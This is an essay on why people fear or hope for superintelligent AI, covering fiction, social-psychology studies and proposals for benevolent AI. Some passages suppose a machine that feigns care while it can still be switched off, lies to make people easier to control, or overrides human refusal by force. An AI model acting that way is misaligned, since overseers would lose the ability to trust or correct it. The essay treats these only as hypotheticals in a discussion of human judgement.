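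The survey described the uprising only as the possibility that computers might become "more powerful than us", with no mention of hostility. Even so, 45% of people were concerned about it and only 7% were excited. Some of those concerned may have assumed hostility because of films, while others may dislike the thought of being less powerful than computers. The survey predates today's chatbots, so opinions may have changed.

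The pattern may arise partly because fictional machines so often begin as servants. Dihal argues that a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that these qualities would also let it choose not to. For example, a robot butler that can anticipate what you want can also decide that it would prefer to do something else. According to Resenha Crítica's book review *AI Narratives*, Dihal traces stories of robot uprisings to "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools". Readers who know how humans have treated slaves can easily see why a mistreated machine might want revenge. The God of monotheism was never anyone's servant, so he has no such grievance.

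### Why plots need an adversary

Storytellers have a more practical reason to avoid benevolent machines, because a story needs something to go wrong. If a detective had a machine that knew everything, could do almost anything and wanted only to help, it would name the murderer immediately or prevent the murder. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots laws that forbid them to harm humans, but as Dihal puts it in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" Most of his plots depend on the laws failing or conflicting.

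Some writers have managed to tell stories about benevolent machines. In Asimov's later novels, the robot Daneel comes to care about humanity as a whole and secretly guides its history for thousands of years. Because he works in secret, the human characters still have problems to solve. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a rich and peaceful civilisation run by vastly intelligent machines called Minds. The Royal Society report calls these books the most sustained fictional picture of a society governed by benevolent AI. Banks sets most of his conflicts at the Culture's borders, among people who don't share its values, and the hero of the first novel fights against the Culture.

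The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with those of Japanese fiction, which appear more often as friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon. Japanese stories need adversaries too, so that need can't fully explain why machines are so often the villains in Western fiction.

Religious storytellers face the same difficulty with an all-good God, and often make a devil or human disobedience the adversary. But believers also affirm God's goodness in prayers, hymns and creeds, which don't have to keep an audience in suspense. People have had far fewer chances to learn about superintelligence outside stories and warnings.

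A superintelligence can seem to have God's power without God's goodness. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes being captivated by the idea of a machine with complete power over humanity, despite thinking it fairly unlikely. Wulfsohn compares the idea's appeal to that of Superman's abilities, but expected such a machine to bring "our salvation, our extinction, or worse".

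People have described superhuman goodness for many centuries, mostly in religion, even if they find it hard to keep such a being clearly in mind. So a general failure of imagination can't explain why they rarely describe machines that way. The explanation must involve something more specific, such as the machine's traditional role as a servant, or the way people react to a powerful mind whose intentions they don't know.

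## Why does a powerful mind seem threatening?

When people meet a stranger, they usually want to know whether she means well before they ask how capable she is. According to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, they judge warmth within a fraction of a second, more quickly than competence. This is sensible, since her intentions determine whether her skill is likely to help or harm them. A superintelligence is extraordinarily capable by definition, but people have to guess whether it would mean well.

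Several psychological mechanisms might lead people to suspect a powerful mind of bad intentions. Most of the evidence comes from studies of how people judge other people, and some of it applies to imaginary minds much better than the rest.

### Does cleverness make someone seem cold?

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers who rated a man highly for his physique tended to rate him highly for intelligence and character too. This was an early example of the halo effect. The effect should also make a brilliant mind seem kind, which is roughly what people expected of OmegaAI.

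Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, found the opposite pattern, which psychologists call the compensation effect. Participants read about two people or two groups, one of which behaved much more competently than the other. Nothing in the descriptions suggested that either was warmer, but participants judged the more competent one colder. When the researchers made one warmer instead, participants judged it less competent.

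Schmitz, Vanbeneden and Yzerbyt (2024), in *The many faces of compensation*, used a similar procedure and also looked at what people pictured. They told 136 Americans about two invented groups, Green and Blue. One group did mostly competent things and the other mostly incompetent things, but both did equal numbers of warm and cold things. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the more competent group 3.42 for warmth and the less competent group 3.77. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

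The difference was much larger in the faces people imagined. From each of 350 pairs of blurry faces, participants chose the one that looked more like a member of one of the groups. The researchers averaged these choices to produce a typical face for each group. Other people, who knew nothing about the groups, rated the abler group's face 3.24 for warmth and the other face 5.24. They also rated the abler group's face as less trustworthy and far more dominant, but hardly any more competent. When people try to picture ability, they seem to picture someone who could dominate them.

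Whether people see intelligence as a sign of warmth (a halo effect) or coldness (a compensation effect) seems to depend on how they compare the two traits. In *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception*, Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt had 68 people rate 50 photographed faces for intelligence and warmth, rating every face on one trait before starting on the other. The faces that seemed more intelligent also seemed warmer. Another 33 people rated both traits for each face before moving on to the next, and the faces that seemed more intelligent on average seemed colder. Rating both traits together may prompt people to ask whether a face is more clever than warm, or the reverse.

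Compensation also seems specific to warmth and competence. *Direct and Indirect Dimensional Compensation* reports that the halo effect returns when people rate a third trait, such as health. So people aren't simply trying to be fair by giving each side a good trait.

### A machine beside a human

Compensation might explain why people seem to think well of an intelligent machine on its own but less well of it beside a human. People who read about OmegaAI expected it to care more about acting well as it became more intelligent. But people asked to compare a computer with a human doubted that the computer would ever have greater moral intelligence. Perhaps the comparison leads people to credit the machine with ability and the human with warmth.

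This is only a hypothesis. Myers and Everett had separate groups of people rate OmegaAI and Tom, a human, so nobody compared the two directly. People still rated Tom higher for moral motivation, so humans have some advantage even without a direct comparison. A better test would have some people rate a superintelligent machine alone and others rate it alongside a human.

The closest evidence is mixed. People rate language models as more competent than humans, so compensation predicts that they should also see them as colder, but Wu and colleagues found no such difference. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), changing how competent an AI manager seemed had no reliable effect on how warm it seemed.

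*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) gives the hypothesis a little more support. People who played a game with two AI partners tended to prefer the one that seemed less competent. But in at least one of the studies, when people described their partners in their own words, they were slightly more positive about the competent ones. We'd expect this if competence looks good on its own but bad in a comparison, though preferring a partner is not the same as finding it warm.

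*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (Tian, 2026) tested something closer to the hypothesis, but with language models as the judges. When seven models rated "a human" and "an AI system" in separate prompts, neither scored reliably higher on trustworthiness or moral judgement. When the models rated both on a single scale, together with a dog, a calculator, a corporation and a professional, the human scored higher on both traits. Language models are trained on human writing, so the result may reflect a human habit, but their later training may also have led them to give AI modest ratings.

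Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt describe research in which compensation also depended on people thinking that the higher group deserved its status and that the two groups were not in conflict. Someone who imagines a machine taking over the world presumably doesn't think the machine deserves its power or that it is at peace with humans. That person may well see the machine as cold, but because it threatens human interests rather than because it is clever.

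### A mind that acts but doesn't feel

People may also distrust a powerful mind because they doubt that it can feel anything. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, a robot called Kismet and God. Each survey asked about one ability or judgement, such as which of two characters was better able to feel pain. The researchers then analysed 2,399 completed surveys to find abilities that people tended to attribute to the same characters.

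They found two groups of abilities. The first, which they called experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. The second, agency, included self-control, planning, memory, thought and morality. Respondents rated adult humans high in both, and God high in agency but low in experience. According to The Harvard Crimson's *How do we know who has a mind?*, they ranked God equal to the robot in experience and below the dead woman. Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau note in *Expanding the Mind Club* that psychologists still debate whether two dimensions are enough.

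In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated 14 AI systems as having low to moderate agency and little experience. A superintelligence would presumably seem to have much more agency, so people would see it much as they see God. They would then readily blame it but feel little pity for it. In the website surveys, people thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience.

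People who think a mind can't suffer can easily conclude that it can't sympathise with those who do. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated the AI highly for rationality and intelligence but not for emotion or compassion. The paper compares this to the old remark that psychopaths "know the words but not the music".

But God doesn't fit this explanation well. Most of the website's respondents were Christians, whose religion describes God as loving, and they still thought of God as having little experience. So people can see a powerful mind as both unfeeling in this sense and perfectly good. Perhaps believers don't think love depends on being able to feel hunger and fear. Or perhaps their religion assures them of God's goodness, and they would be more suspicious of an unfeeling mind without that assurance.

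Giving a machine feelings doesn't necessarily make people more comfortable with it. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner told some people that a supercomputer could feel and others that it could plan and control itself. Those who read that it could feel found it more unsettling. Something can be unsettling without being dangerous, but the result still counts against the idea that people fear machines mainly because machines are unfeeling.

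### When suspicion pays

In 2000, the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, which holds that evolution has given people some biases because certain mistakes are more harmful than others. Smoke alarms work on the same principle. They are sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast because missing a real fire would be much worse than a false alarm.

Suppose a group of foragers sometimes sees strangers near its camp. Hiding from a stranger always works but takes an hour away from foraging. Two in every 100 strangers are enemies, and if the foragers trust an enemy, he steals food that took 100 hours to gather. Foragers who trust all 100 strangers lose 200 hours of work, while those who hide from all of them lose 100 hours. The suspicious foragers do better even though they are wrong about 98 of the strangers.

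Now suppose that the strangers are so powerful that a hostile one would destroy the whole camp, a loss of 10,000 hours. Hiding is then worthwhile as long as more than one stranger in 10,000 is hostile. These strangers could be far nicer on average than the first group, and it would still make sense to be more careful around them. The simplest reason why a powerful mind seems threatening may be that it could do more harm if it were hostile. People can see it as a threat for this reason without believing that power makes anyone worse.

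The essay in Quillette applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that our ancestors had good reason to be wary of any sign of unfamiliar people, especially signs of strength. The tracks of 20 people are scarier than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon is scarier than a fishing pole. The essay suggests that we now react the same way to aliens, ghosts and AI. Ghost stories, for example, often assume that death turns an ordinary person into a remorseless pursuer. But the essay offers no experiment connecting this wariness to fear of AI.

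In their own studies, Haselton and Buss found that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them, while women tend to underestimate men's commitment. They argued that a missed chance to have children hurt men's reproductive success more than an embarrassing rejection did, whereas a woman who trusted an unreliable man might have had to raise a child alone. So error management can produce hope as well as fear. For example, a sick person loses a few minutes by praying to a god who doesn't exist, but might miss a cure by failing to pray to one who does.

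We therefore can't use the theory to predict whether people will fear a superintelligence or feel hopeful about it until we know which mistake would be worse. If the machine could cure most diseases, people who avoided a friendly one would lose far more than an hour of foraging. But a hostile one might kill everybody, and hiding from it might not work.

People can also act cautiously toward someone without thinking badly of them. The foragers could hide from every stranger while knowing that 98 in 100 are harmless. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson made this objection to error management theory, arguing that when one mistake would do more harm than another, that difference can explain cautious behaviour without any bias in what people believe. The wish for human control over AI in the polls may be caution of this kind.

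### Why good behaviour proves so little

People also give bad news more weight than good news, which psychologists call negativity bias. If a neighbour looks after your keys for ten years and then uses them to rob you, you will think he is dishonest despite the ten years.

When people judge ability, they often give more weight to successes than to failures, but they tend to do the opposite when they judge morality. A student who once proves a very difficult theorem is obviously good at mathematics, even if she gets many easy sums wrong. In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer argued that people think only a skilled person can perform well, though a skilled person can also perform badly. For morality, people assume that a dishonest person can behave honestly when it suits him, but that an honest person rarely behaves dishonestly.

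If people judge a superintelligence in the same way, one astonishing discovery will convince them that it is brilliant, but they may still doubt its goodness after years of good behaviour. Their doubt may be reasonable, because a machine that was only pretending to care would have good reason to behave well while others could still switch it off.

Negativity bias, however, requires some negative information. In the OmegaAI experiments that measured moral motivation, participants had read nothing bad about the machine's character, and they expected its motives to improve as it became smarter. The bias might therefore explain why a few alarming stories about AI outweigh many reassuring ones, but not why anyone would distrust a mind they had heard nothing about.

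### The belief that power corrupts

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". Anyone who believes this about minds in general will expect even a superintelligence that starts out kind to become corrupt, since it might have more power than any emperor.

In 2003, the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson reviewed research on how power affects people and argued that it makes them focus more on rewards and less on threats, and act with less restraint. In one experiment they described, researchers put one member of a three-person group in charge and later brought in a plate of cookies. The person in charge was more likely to take a second cookie and to eat it with an open mouth.

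This is rude but not cruel. If power mainly removes restraint, it should make people act more on whatever motives they already have, good or bad. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested this idea in 2012. They first measured how important being a moral person was to each participant's identity. Some participants then wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Afterwards, everyone could take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their own chances in a $100 lottery, knowing that the pool would run out if people took too much.

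People who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however much they valued being moral. Among those who had written about feeling powerful, people who cared little about being moral took about 7.5 points, and people who cared a lot took about 5.5. A survey of working adults found a similar pattern in how they treated their employers. So feeling powerful made some people greedier and others more generous. But the feeling was brief and the temptation small, so the result may not hold for people with real power, such as those who rule a country.

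Even if absolute power did corrupt every human, it might not corrupt a machine, because humans evolved to want status, wealth and mates, and power helps them get these. But people could still fear a powerful machine because they apply what they know about human rulers to it. The OmegaAI experiments give this idea only limited support. In two of the studies, people thought Tom became more dangerous when he became superhumanly intelligent, but did not think the same of OmegaAI. Myers and Everett suggest that people find it less natural to imagine a machine as cruel or sadistic. But in their final study, people expected both to become more dangerous, and OmegaAI more so than Tom. Intelligence also isn't the same as power, and nobody has yet asked participants whether they would expect OmegaAI to stay honest if it ran a government.

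### Minds made of the wrong stuff

The psychologist Iris Berent proposes a different explanation in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). She argues that people are intuitive dualists, who instinctively think of mind and matter as completely separate even if they know that thinking happens in the brain. We expect a ball to move only when something pushes it, but when a person gets up from the couch and walks to the fridge, we assume that her wishes moved her.

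A thinking machine is an object, but it behaves as if it had wishes, so it doesn't fit into the category of either mind or matter. Berent thinks that people resolve this conflict by imagining that the machine has an immaterial mind. The mixture of mind and matter still frightens them, and they mistake their fear for a sign that the machine is hostile. She finds the same pattern in Frankenstein's monster and in the golem, a clay man from Jewish legend who comes to life and rebels.

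Part of this account has some support. In a small study of 30 people, McKee and colleagues found that participants were more willing to say that an AI system had "a mind of its own" than that an ordinary tool with a similar use did. But Berent offers no experiment showing that seeing a mind in AI makes people afraid of it. If she is right, people with stronger dualist beliefs should be more afraid of thinking machines, which researchers could easily check.

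Her theory also seems to predict the wrong fears. If mixing mind and matter is frightening in itself, people should fear Siri, which they rate as fairly warm, and Homer's listeners should have feared the golden attendants who help Hephaestus. An intuitive dualist should find a ghost quite easy to accept, since it is a mind without matter, yet people find ghosts terrifying. Their ease with Siri and their terror of ghosts make more sense if people fear minds whose power and intentions they can't judge, whatever those minds are made of.

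### Can a bias show that a fear is mistaken?

Suppose an anxious man worries about his stove every time he leaves the house. We can explain his worry without knowing anything about the stove, which is a good reason not to treat it as evidence of a fire. But the stove may still be on, and someone has to check it to find out.

If people would fear a superintelligent mind whether or not it was dangerous, then their widespread fear is very little evidence of danger, though they could still be right. Berent accepts this, writing that her argument doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible. She thought such a rebellion was nowhere in sight for a separate reason, which was that the AI of 2020 lacked common sense. Siri, for instance, would respond to a request for restaurants that weren't McDonald's with a list of McDonald's restaurants. Today's language models handle such requests easily, so that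 reassurance is out of date, even though human psychology is presumably the same as it was in 2020.

Bias can produce optimism as well as fear. People might trust a brilliant machine that doesn't care about them because of a halo effect, or reject a kind one because of an old fear of strangers.

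## What would superhuman benevolence be, and why is it hard to picture?

Power far beyond anything we have met is fairly easy to picture, because we can take something people already do and imagine more of it. We can imagine a runner who covers a hundred metres in one second instead of ten, or a general who wins every battle instead of most of them.

Goodness has no agreed scale that we can extend. Suppose a kind nurse becomes a thousand times kinder. She might treat a thousand times as many patients, but that would mostly show she had become faster. She might also give away everything she owns, forbid her patients to smoke, or campaign for laboratory mice. People disagree about which of these would make her a better person, and some would think the smoking ban made her worse.

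Knowing more doesn't always make it clear how to be benevolent. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* imagines a child asking a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. The robot has to consider the child's health, his parents' wishes and how sad he is, as well as how much force to use if he starts eating without permission. Knowing more about nutrition would settle part of this. But the essay argues that better predictions can't tell the robot how to value the outcomes, which is what people mostly disagree about.

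Some moral disagreements are easier to resolve. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents, so a mind that knew which side was safer could give an answer that ought to satisfy everyone. If all moral disagreements were like this, a cleverer mind would be measurably better at doing good.

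### Moral breadth and moral depth

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes two ways moral thinking can grow. Moral breadth is how much of the world a mind takes into account, including which people, animals and future generations, and how finely it distinguishes between them. Moral depth is how thoroughly it reasons about them, for example how far ahead it traces the effects of an action. Someone who splits a relief fund equally among a million strangers considers many people but reasons little about each, while a parent who lies awake over one child's choice of school reasons at length about a single person.

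The main example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who has links to all four. A moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector too. Punishing all three quickly stops extreme views from reaching the moderates, but the connector resents it, and the resentment slowly spreads to everyone. A moderator who lacks depth, and looks only two steps ahead, scores the harsher option at −0.088 and the milder one at −0.297, where numbers closer to zero are better. Over the long run, the milder option is better, at −0.634 against −0.955. A moderator who lacks breadth might lump the connector in with the extremists, and then could not punish the extremists alone, however far ahead he looked.

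A limited mind has to trade breadth against depth. In a simple version of the model, the amount of thinking required is αb + βbH^p, where b is breadth, H is depth, and α, β and p are constants. Breadth is the number of individuals or groups a mind distinguishes, plus the links between them. Depth is the number of steps it looks ahead. If p is 1 and looking ahead accounts for nearly all the thinking, a mind that doubles its breadth can look only half as far ahead. A superintelligence could do much more thinking, so it could consider more beings than any human does and also think harder about each of them.

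This gives a fairly clear meaning to superhuman moral thinking, but not to superhuman benevolence. Kanwal and colleagues take no position on what is valuable. Their model starts with a formula for welfare, and someone still has to decide how much weight the formula gives a mouse. Breadth and depth also measure moral competence more than moral motivation, and even the confidence trickster has moral competence.

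### What we would want if we knew better

Yudkowsky remarks in *Creating Friendly AI* that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about how a perfectly friendly AI would behave, partly because they imagine it doing different jobs, such as running a city's traffic or a whole solar system. So instead of listing what a good superintelligence should value, he describes how well it would behave despite its programmers' mistakes. A perfect Friendly AI does the friendly thing even if one of its programmers was wrong about what that is, and a "truly perfect" one does so even if all of them were wrong.

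If all the programmers are wrong, the right answer has to come from somewhere else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should come from what humanity would want under better conditions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

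Yudkowsky extends this idea from missing facts to poor thinking and flawed character. His machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed. For example, Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred but also hope to become someone who hates nobody. If he were that person, he would probably not want to kill Steve.

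Some of these wishes would be easier to explain to us than others, a difference Yudkowsky calls "distance". Fred would accept a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it. He would need a long education before a medium-distance wish seemed obvious, and a long-distance wish would make no sense to him. Some of what a superhumanly good mind wanted might be at long distance from us, in which case we couldn't picture it.

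The method might not produce benevolence. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people cared about being nice, even after this improvement. The rest might agree to let anyone with a powerful computer create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to fix the result in advance, because he thought programmers who tried would make their own mistakes. Instead, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the project.

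### A machine that loves us

In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing doubts that even a superintelligence could compute what idealised versions of billions of people would want, or that their wishes would agree about much. He proposes instructing an AI to love humanity instead. He means the love between close friends and relatives, and the selfless love that responds to suffering, but not romantic love. In research he cites, people found it contradictory to say that someone loved a person without being invested in that person's well-being for its own sake. Love of this kind therefore includes benevolence. It is also familiar, so a machine could study real loving relationships, but it would have no idealised people to study.

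Like any good friend, a loving machine would not grant every wish. If a man wanted to see his enemy destitute, for example, a machine that loved them both would refuse to help.

But human love is an odd model for loving eight billion people equally, because we love a few people far more than the rest. We might doubt that a father really loved his daughter if he loved every other child just as much. Prinzing answers that impartiality is equal partiality towards everyone. That may be right, but it weakens his point about examples, because there are few cases of such love for a machine to study.

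The machine would also have to know whom to love. Prinzing is inclined to include all persons, but people disagree about who counts as one. He notes that a machine that loved fetuses and animals might prevent abortions and meat eating. He suggests letting the machine work out what "person" means. Even then, it could harm people if it were mistaken about what is good for them. Prinzing's example is a religious zealot who converts people by force and sincerely believes that this helps them. But he expects a superintelligence to understand well-being better than the zealot does.

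The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar proposal at a conference in August 2025. He said developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, because a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to do this. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the comparison and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

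The comparison has other problems too. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she doesn't let it decide where the family lives. Many mothers would also put their own child ahead of a hundred strangers. Children normally grow up and take charge of their own lives, but humans might never catch up with a superintelligence.

### Why we might not welcome it

A mind much wiser than ours might be tempted to treat us like children. The New Atlantis discusses AI researcher Ben Goertzel's suggestion that we may need an "AI Nanny", and objects that individual liberty would become meaningless under one. Suppose such a mind knew that your motorcycle was likely to kill you. It could warn you, hide your keys or quietly alter your taste for speed. People who agreed about the danger could still disagree about which of these a good mind would do.

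A superhumanly good mind might also care about animals much more than most of us do. Humans kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year, so even a mind that cared far less about a chicken than about a person might want to change how we live. Pearce argues that a mind that fully understood others' feelings would have to care about them. He doubts that such a mind would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue in our current form. He doesn't think it would wantonly hurt us, but he suggests that it might turn each of us into a "blissful smart angel". Many people would object to that almost as strongly as to being killed.

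Moral progress can look like moral decline to people who haven't lived through it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists. He suggests that something we consider harmless, such as sending children to school, might horrify our descendants just as much. He is certain that something about a much better future would horrify us. That is probably too confident, but we very likely still have important things to learn, as earlier generations did.

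A superintelligence could have enormous power and still interfere very little. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later blog post, Yudkowsky pictures one that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and disappears once nobody needs it. It might end ageing, for instance, but leave people to choose their own careers and marriages. He presents this as his own guess and says programmers should not build it into a machine.

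Such a mind would also be hard to picture because it would stay in the background, leaving very little to see. That restraint is in tension with its benevolence, because it would allow some suffering that it could have prevented. People might also resist such a mind before they found out how gentle it was. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson warned that many would see an attempt to put the world under the control of a "superior love" as an act of war against them.

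### Do we like people who are better than we are?

In *Moral Saints* (1982), the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that we have good reasons not to want ourselves or our friends to be morally perfect. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. A "Loving Saint" finds happiness in making others happy, and a "Rational Saint" gives up ordinary pleasures out of duty. A saint of either kind who is always feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels or play the oboe. Wolf thinks a saint would also have to avoid cynical jokes, because saints look for the best in people. She concludes that there seems to be "a limit to how much morality we can stand".

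Wolf accepts that saints make us uncomfortable partly because they make us feel guilty, but argues that they would also have to neglect good qualities such as wit, taste and artistic skill. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replied that the people we first think of as saints fascinated almost everyone who met them. *Hip to Be Square*, a later reply, argues that Wolf oversimplifies saints and gives too much weight to values outside morality.

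Some of Wolf's argument wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, which might have time both to feed the hungry and to master the oboe. Her point about cynical jokes would still apply, since having more time doesn't make sarcasm kinder. But we can want a mind to run our hospitals even if we wouldn't enjoy its company. Wolf says it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was morally better than Katharine Hepburn, though she thinks Hepburn is just as good a role model.

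Guilt, or at least the fear that others will judge us, seems to matter. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 meat-eating students for three words they associated with vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". On a scale from −3 (extremely immoral) to 3 (extremely moral), the students rated vegetarians only 0.32 points higher than meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points higher. Students who expected a larger gap tended to write more negative words, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.52.

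This doesn't show that the fear of judgement caused the dislike, so the researchers ran a second study with 255 meat-eaters. Some of them thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians on traits such as kindness and intelligence, and the others gave their ratings first. Those who thought about being judged first rated vegetarians slightly worse, with an average of 3.79 compared with 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers were worse. In a follow-up study of 67 people, vegetarians did look down on meat-eaters' morality, but much less than meat-eaters expected.

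Minson and Monin studied students' views of vegetarians, not of machines, and they describe the typical attitude as ambivalence rather than outright dislike. If people react the same way to a superhumanly good machine, some will resent it even if it never criticises anyone, because they will expect it to look down on them. But many believers love a God who they think is perfectly good and will judge them, so people don't always resent a mind that is morally better than they are.

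### How could we tell?

Suppose a superintelligence tells us to close every school and says our grandchildren will be grateful. It may be kinder and wiser than we are. It may be lying, perhaps because uneducated people are easier to control. Or it may care about us and be wrong, like Prinzing's zealot.

There is a strong case that we couldn't tell a good machine from a liar or a well-meaning fool, because all three might give us the same advice and the same reasons for it. We can't judge the advice by whether it seems right, because a mind much better than ours would sometimes give advice that seemed wrong. In the example from Kanwal and colleagues, the moderator who looks two steps ahead would think a wiser colleague had made the worse choice. Someone from 1800 with a veto over the future might have used it to prevent some of the moral progress that followed. But if we stop relying on our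 own sense of right and wrong, we have no grounds for rejecting a machine that really is evil.

The best reply is that people often recognise abilities they don't have. Mathematicians can check proofs they couldn't have found, and people who know nothing about surgery can see which surgeon's patients recover. A machine that was repeatedly right about the facts would earn some trust in its plans. It could also explain its reasons in small steps and let other people and machines look for mistakes. If the case for closing schools was only at medium distance from us, we might eventually find it obvious. Even people who can't agree on what perfect goodness is can usually recognise terrible behaviour, so the Last Judge could at least reject a future in which the machine had killed everyone.

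These checks work better for competence than for motivation. A good record shows that a machine can predict what will happen, but a skilled liar needs that ability too. An explanation that convinces us is also weaker evidence if the machine could have convinced us of almost anything. We would learn more from what it did when helping us set back its other goals and nobody could reward or punish it, but it might suspect that we were watching. Reading its goals from its inner workings would avoid this problem, if anyone learned to do that reliably.

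Until then, we could watch how the machine treats our disagreement. If it gave us years to examine its case against schools and left them open when we said no, that would be some evidence that it respected us, although a patient liar might do the same. If it closed the schools by force, it might still be right about them, but we would have much less reason to believe it.

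## Which expectations about machines are borrowed from human nature?

Writers who fear superintelligence often accuse those who welcome it of projecting human decency onto machines, and are accused in turn of projecting human ambition. Either accusation of anthropomorphism could be right, because people readily attribute human traits to non-human things.

### When people see a person in a machine

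Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo propose in *On seeing human* (2007) that three things make people more likely to attribute human traits to nonhuman things. One is how easily their knowledge of humans comes to mind and seems to apply. Epley says in Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?* that a human lens is the only one we have, and that features such as eyes or a voice can prompt us to use it.

Another reason people anthropomorphise is the wish to understand and predict the things around them. In the five studies of *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues found that this wish makes people anthropomorphise more, for example when a thing seems unpredictable. A car that starts only on some mornings seems to have moods. The last reason is the desire for company, which makes lonely people more likely to see human qualities in a pet or a gadget.

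A superintelligence would be hard to predict and would probably talk fluently, so we should expect people to anthropomorphise it a great deal. But Epley and colleagues set out to explain when people anthropomorphise things, not which human traits they attribute to them. A lonely person might give the machine the traits of a friend, while someone worried about what it will do next might give it those of a conqueror.

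### The case against fear

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says it doesn't supply the goal. He attributes the existence of despots and serial killers to the way natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few people who predict AI's future expect it to develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

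He also thought AI was advancing slowly enough to leave plenty of time for safeguards. It has advanced much faster since, but his point about motives doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, saying that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, but the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the drive has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. We can't tell from two hand-picked species how often intelligence and a drive to dominate occur together, but these examples are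 enough to show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for predicting that AI will kill everyone, made the most detailed version of this case in 2001. In the fourth chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he imagines someone punching a young AI in the nose. A human's fists would clench before he had time to think. The AI would notice that a fist had hit it and start working out how to prevent another punch. It might stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether the punch was necessary. Punching back isn't an obvious solution, because hurting the attacker helps only by discouraging further punches.

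A clever enough AI could work out when retaliation would serve its goals and retaliate then, but it wouldn't feel any need to. Yudkowsky argued that complicated instincts don't appear in source code by themselves. The AI would also have little reason to give itself an instinct to retaliate, because it would save only a tiny fraction of a second and would sometimes make the AI hit back when this damaged its other goals.

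He said the same of selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so animals evolved to put themselves first. An AI might look after its hardware because the hardware is useful, as you might look after a laptop, without valuing itself for its own sake. In his view, a mind is selfish only if something made it selfish, so we shouldn't think of an unselfish AI as a selfish one that has learned to restrain itself.

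Yudkowsky's account of political ambition may help explain why rulers who abuse their power so often think they are doing good. He imagines four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits she wants the perks. The second wants to help the tribe and says, accurately, that he would do about as well as anyone else. The third wants the perks but claims she would be the best chief, and the others can tell she is lying. The fourth sincerely wants to help and wrongly believes he would be far better than his rivals. He wins the most support because he can make grand promises without lying. Over many generations, evolution would favour people who seek power and honestly believe they do so for everyone's benefit.

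An AI has no such ancestors. Yudkowsky thought it was as likely to start biasing its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in a puddle as in favour of itself. He admitted this was a slight exaggeration, since a fault in a machine is more likely to make it value something inside the machine than a tadpole.

### The case against hope

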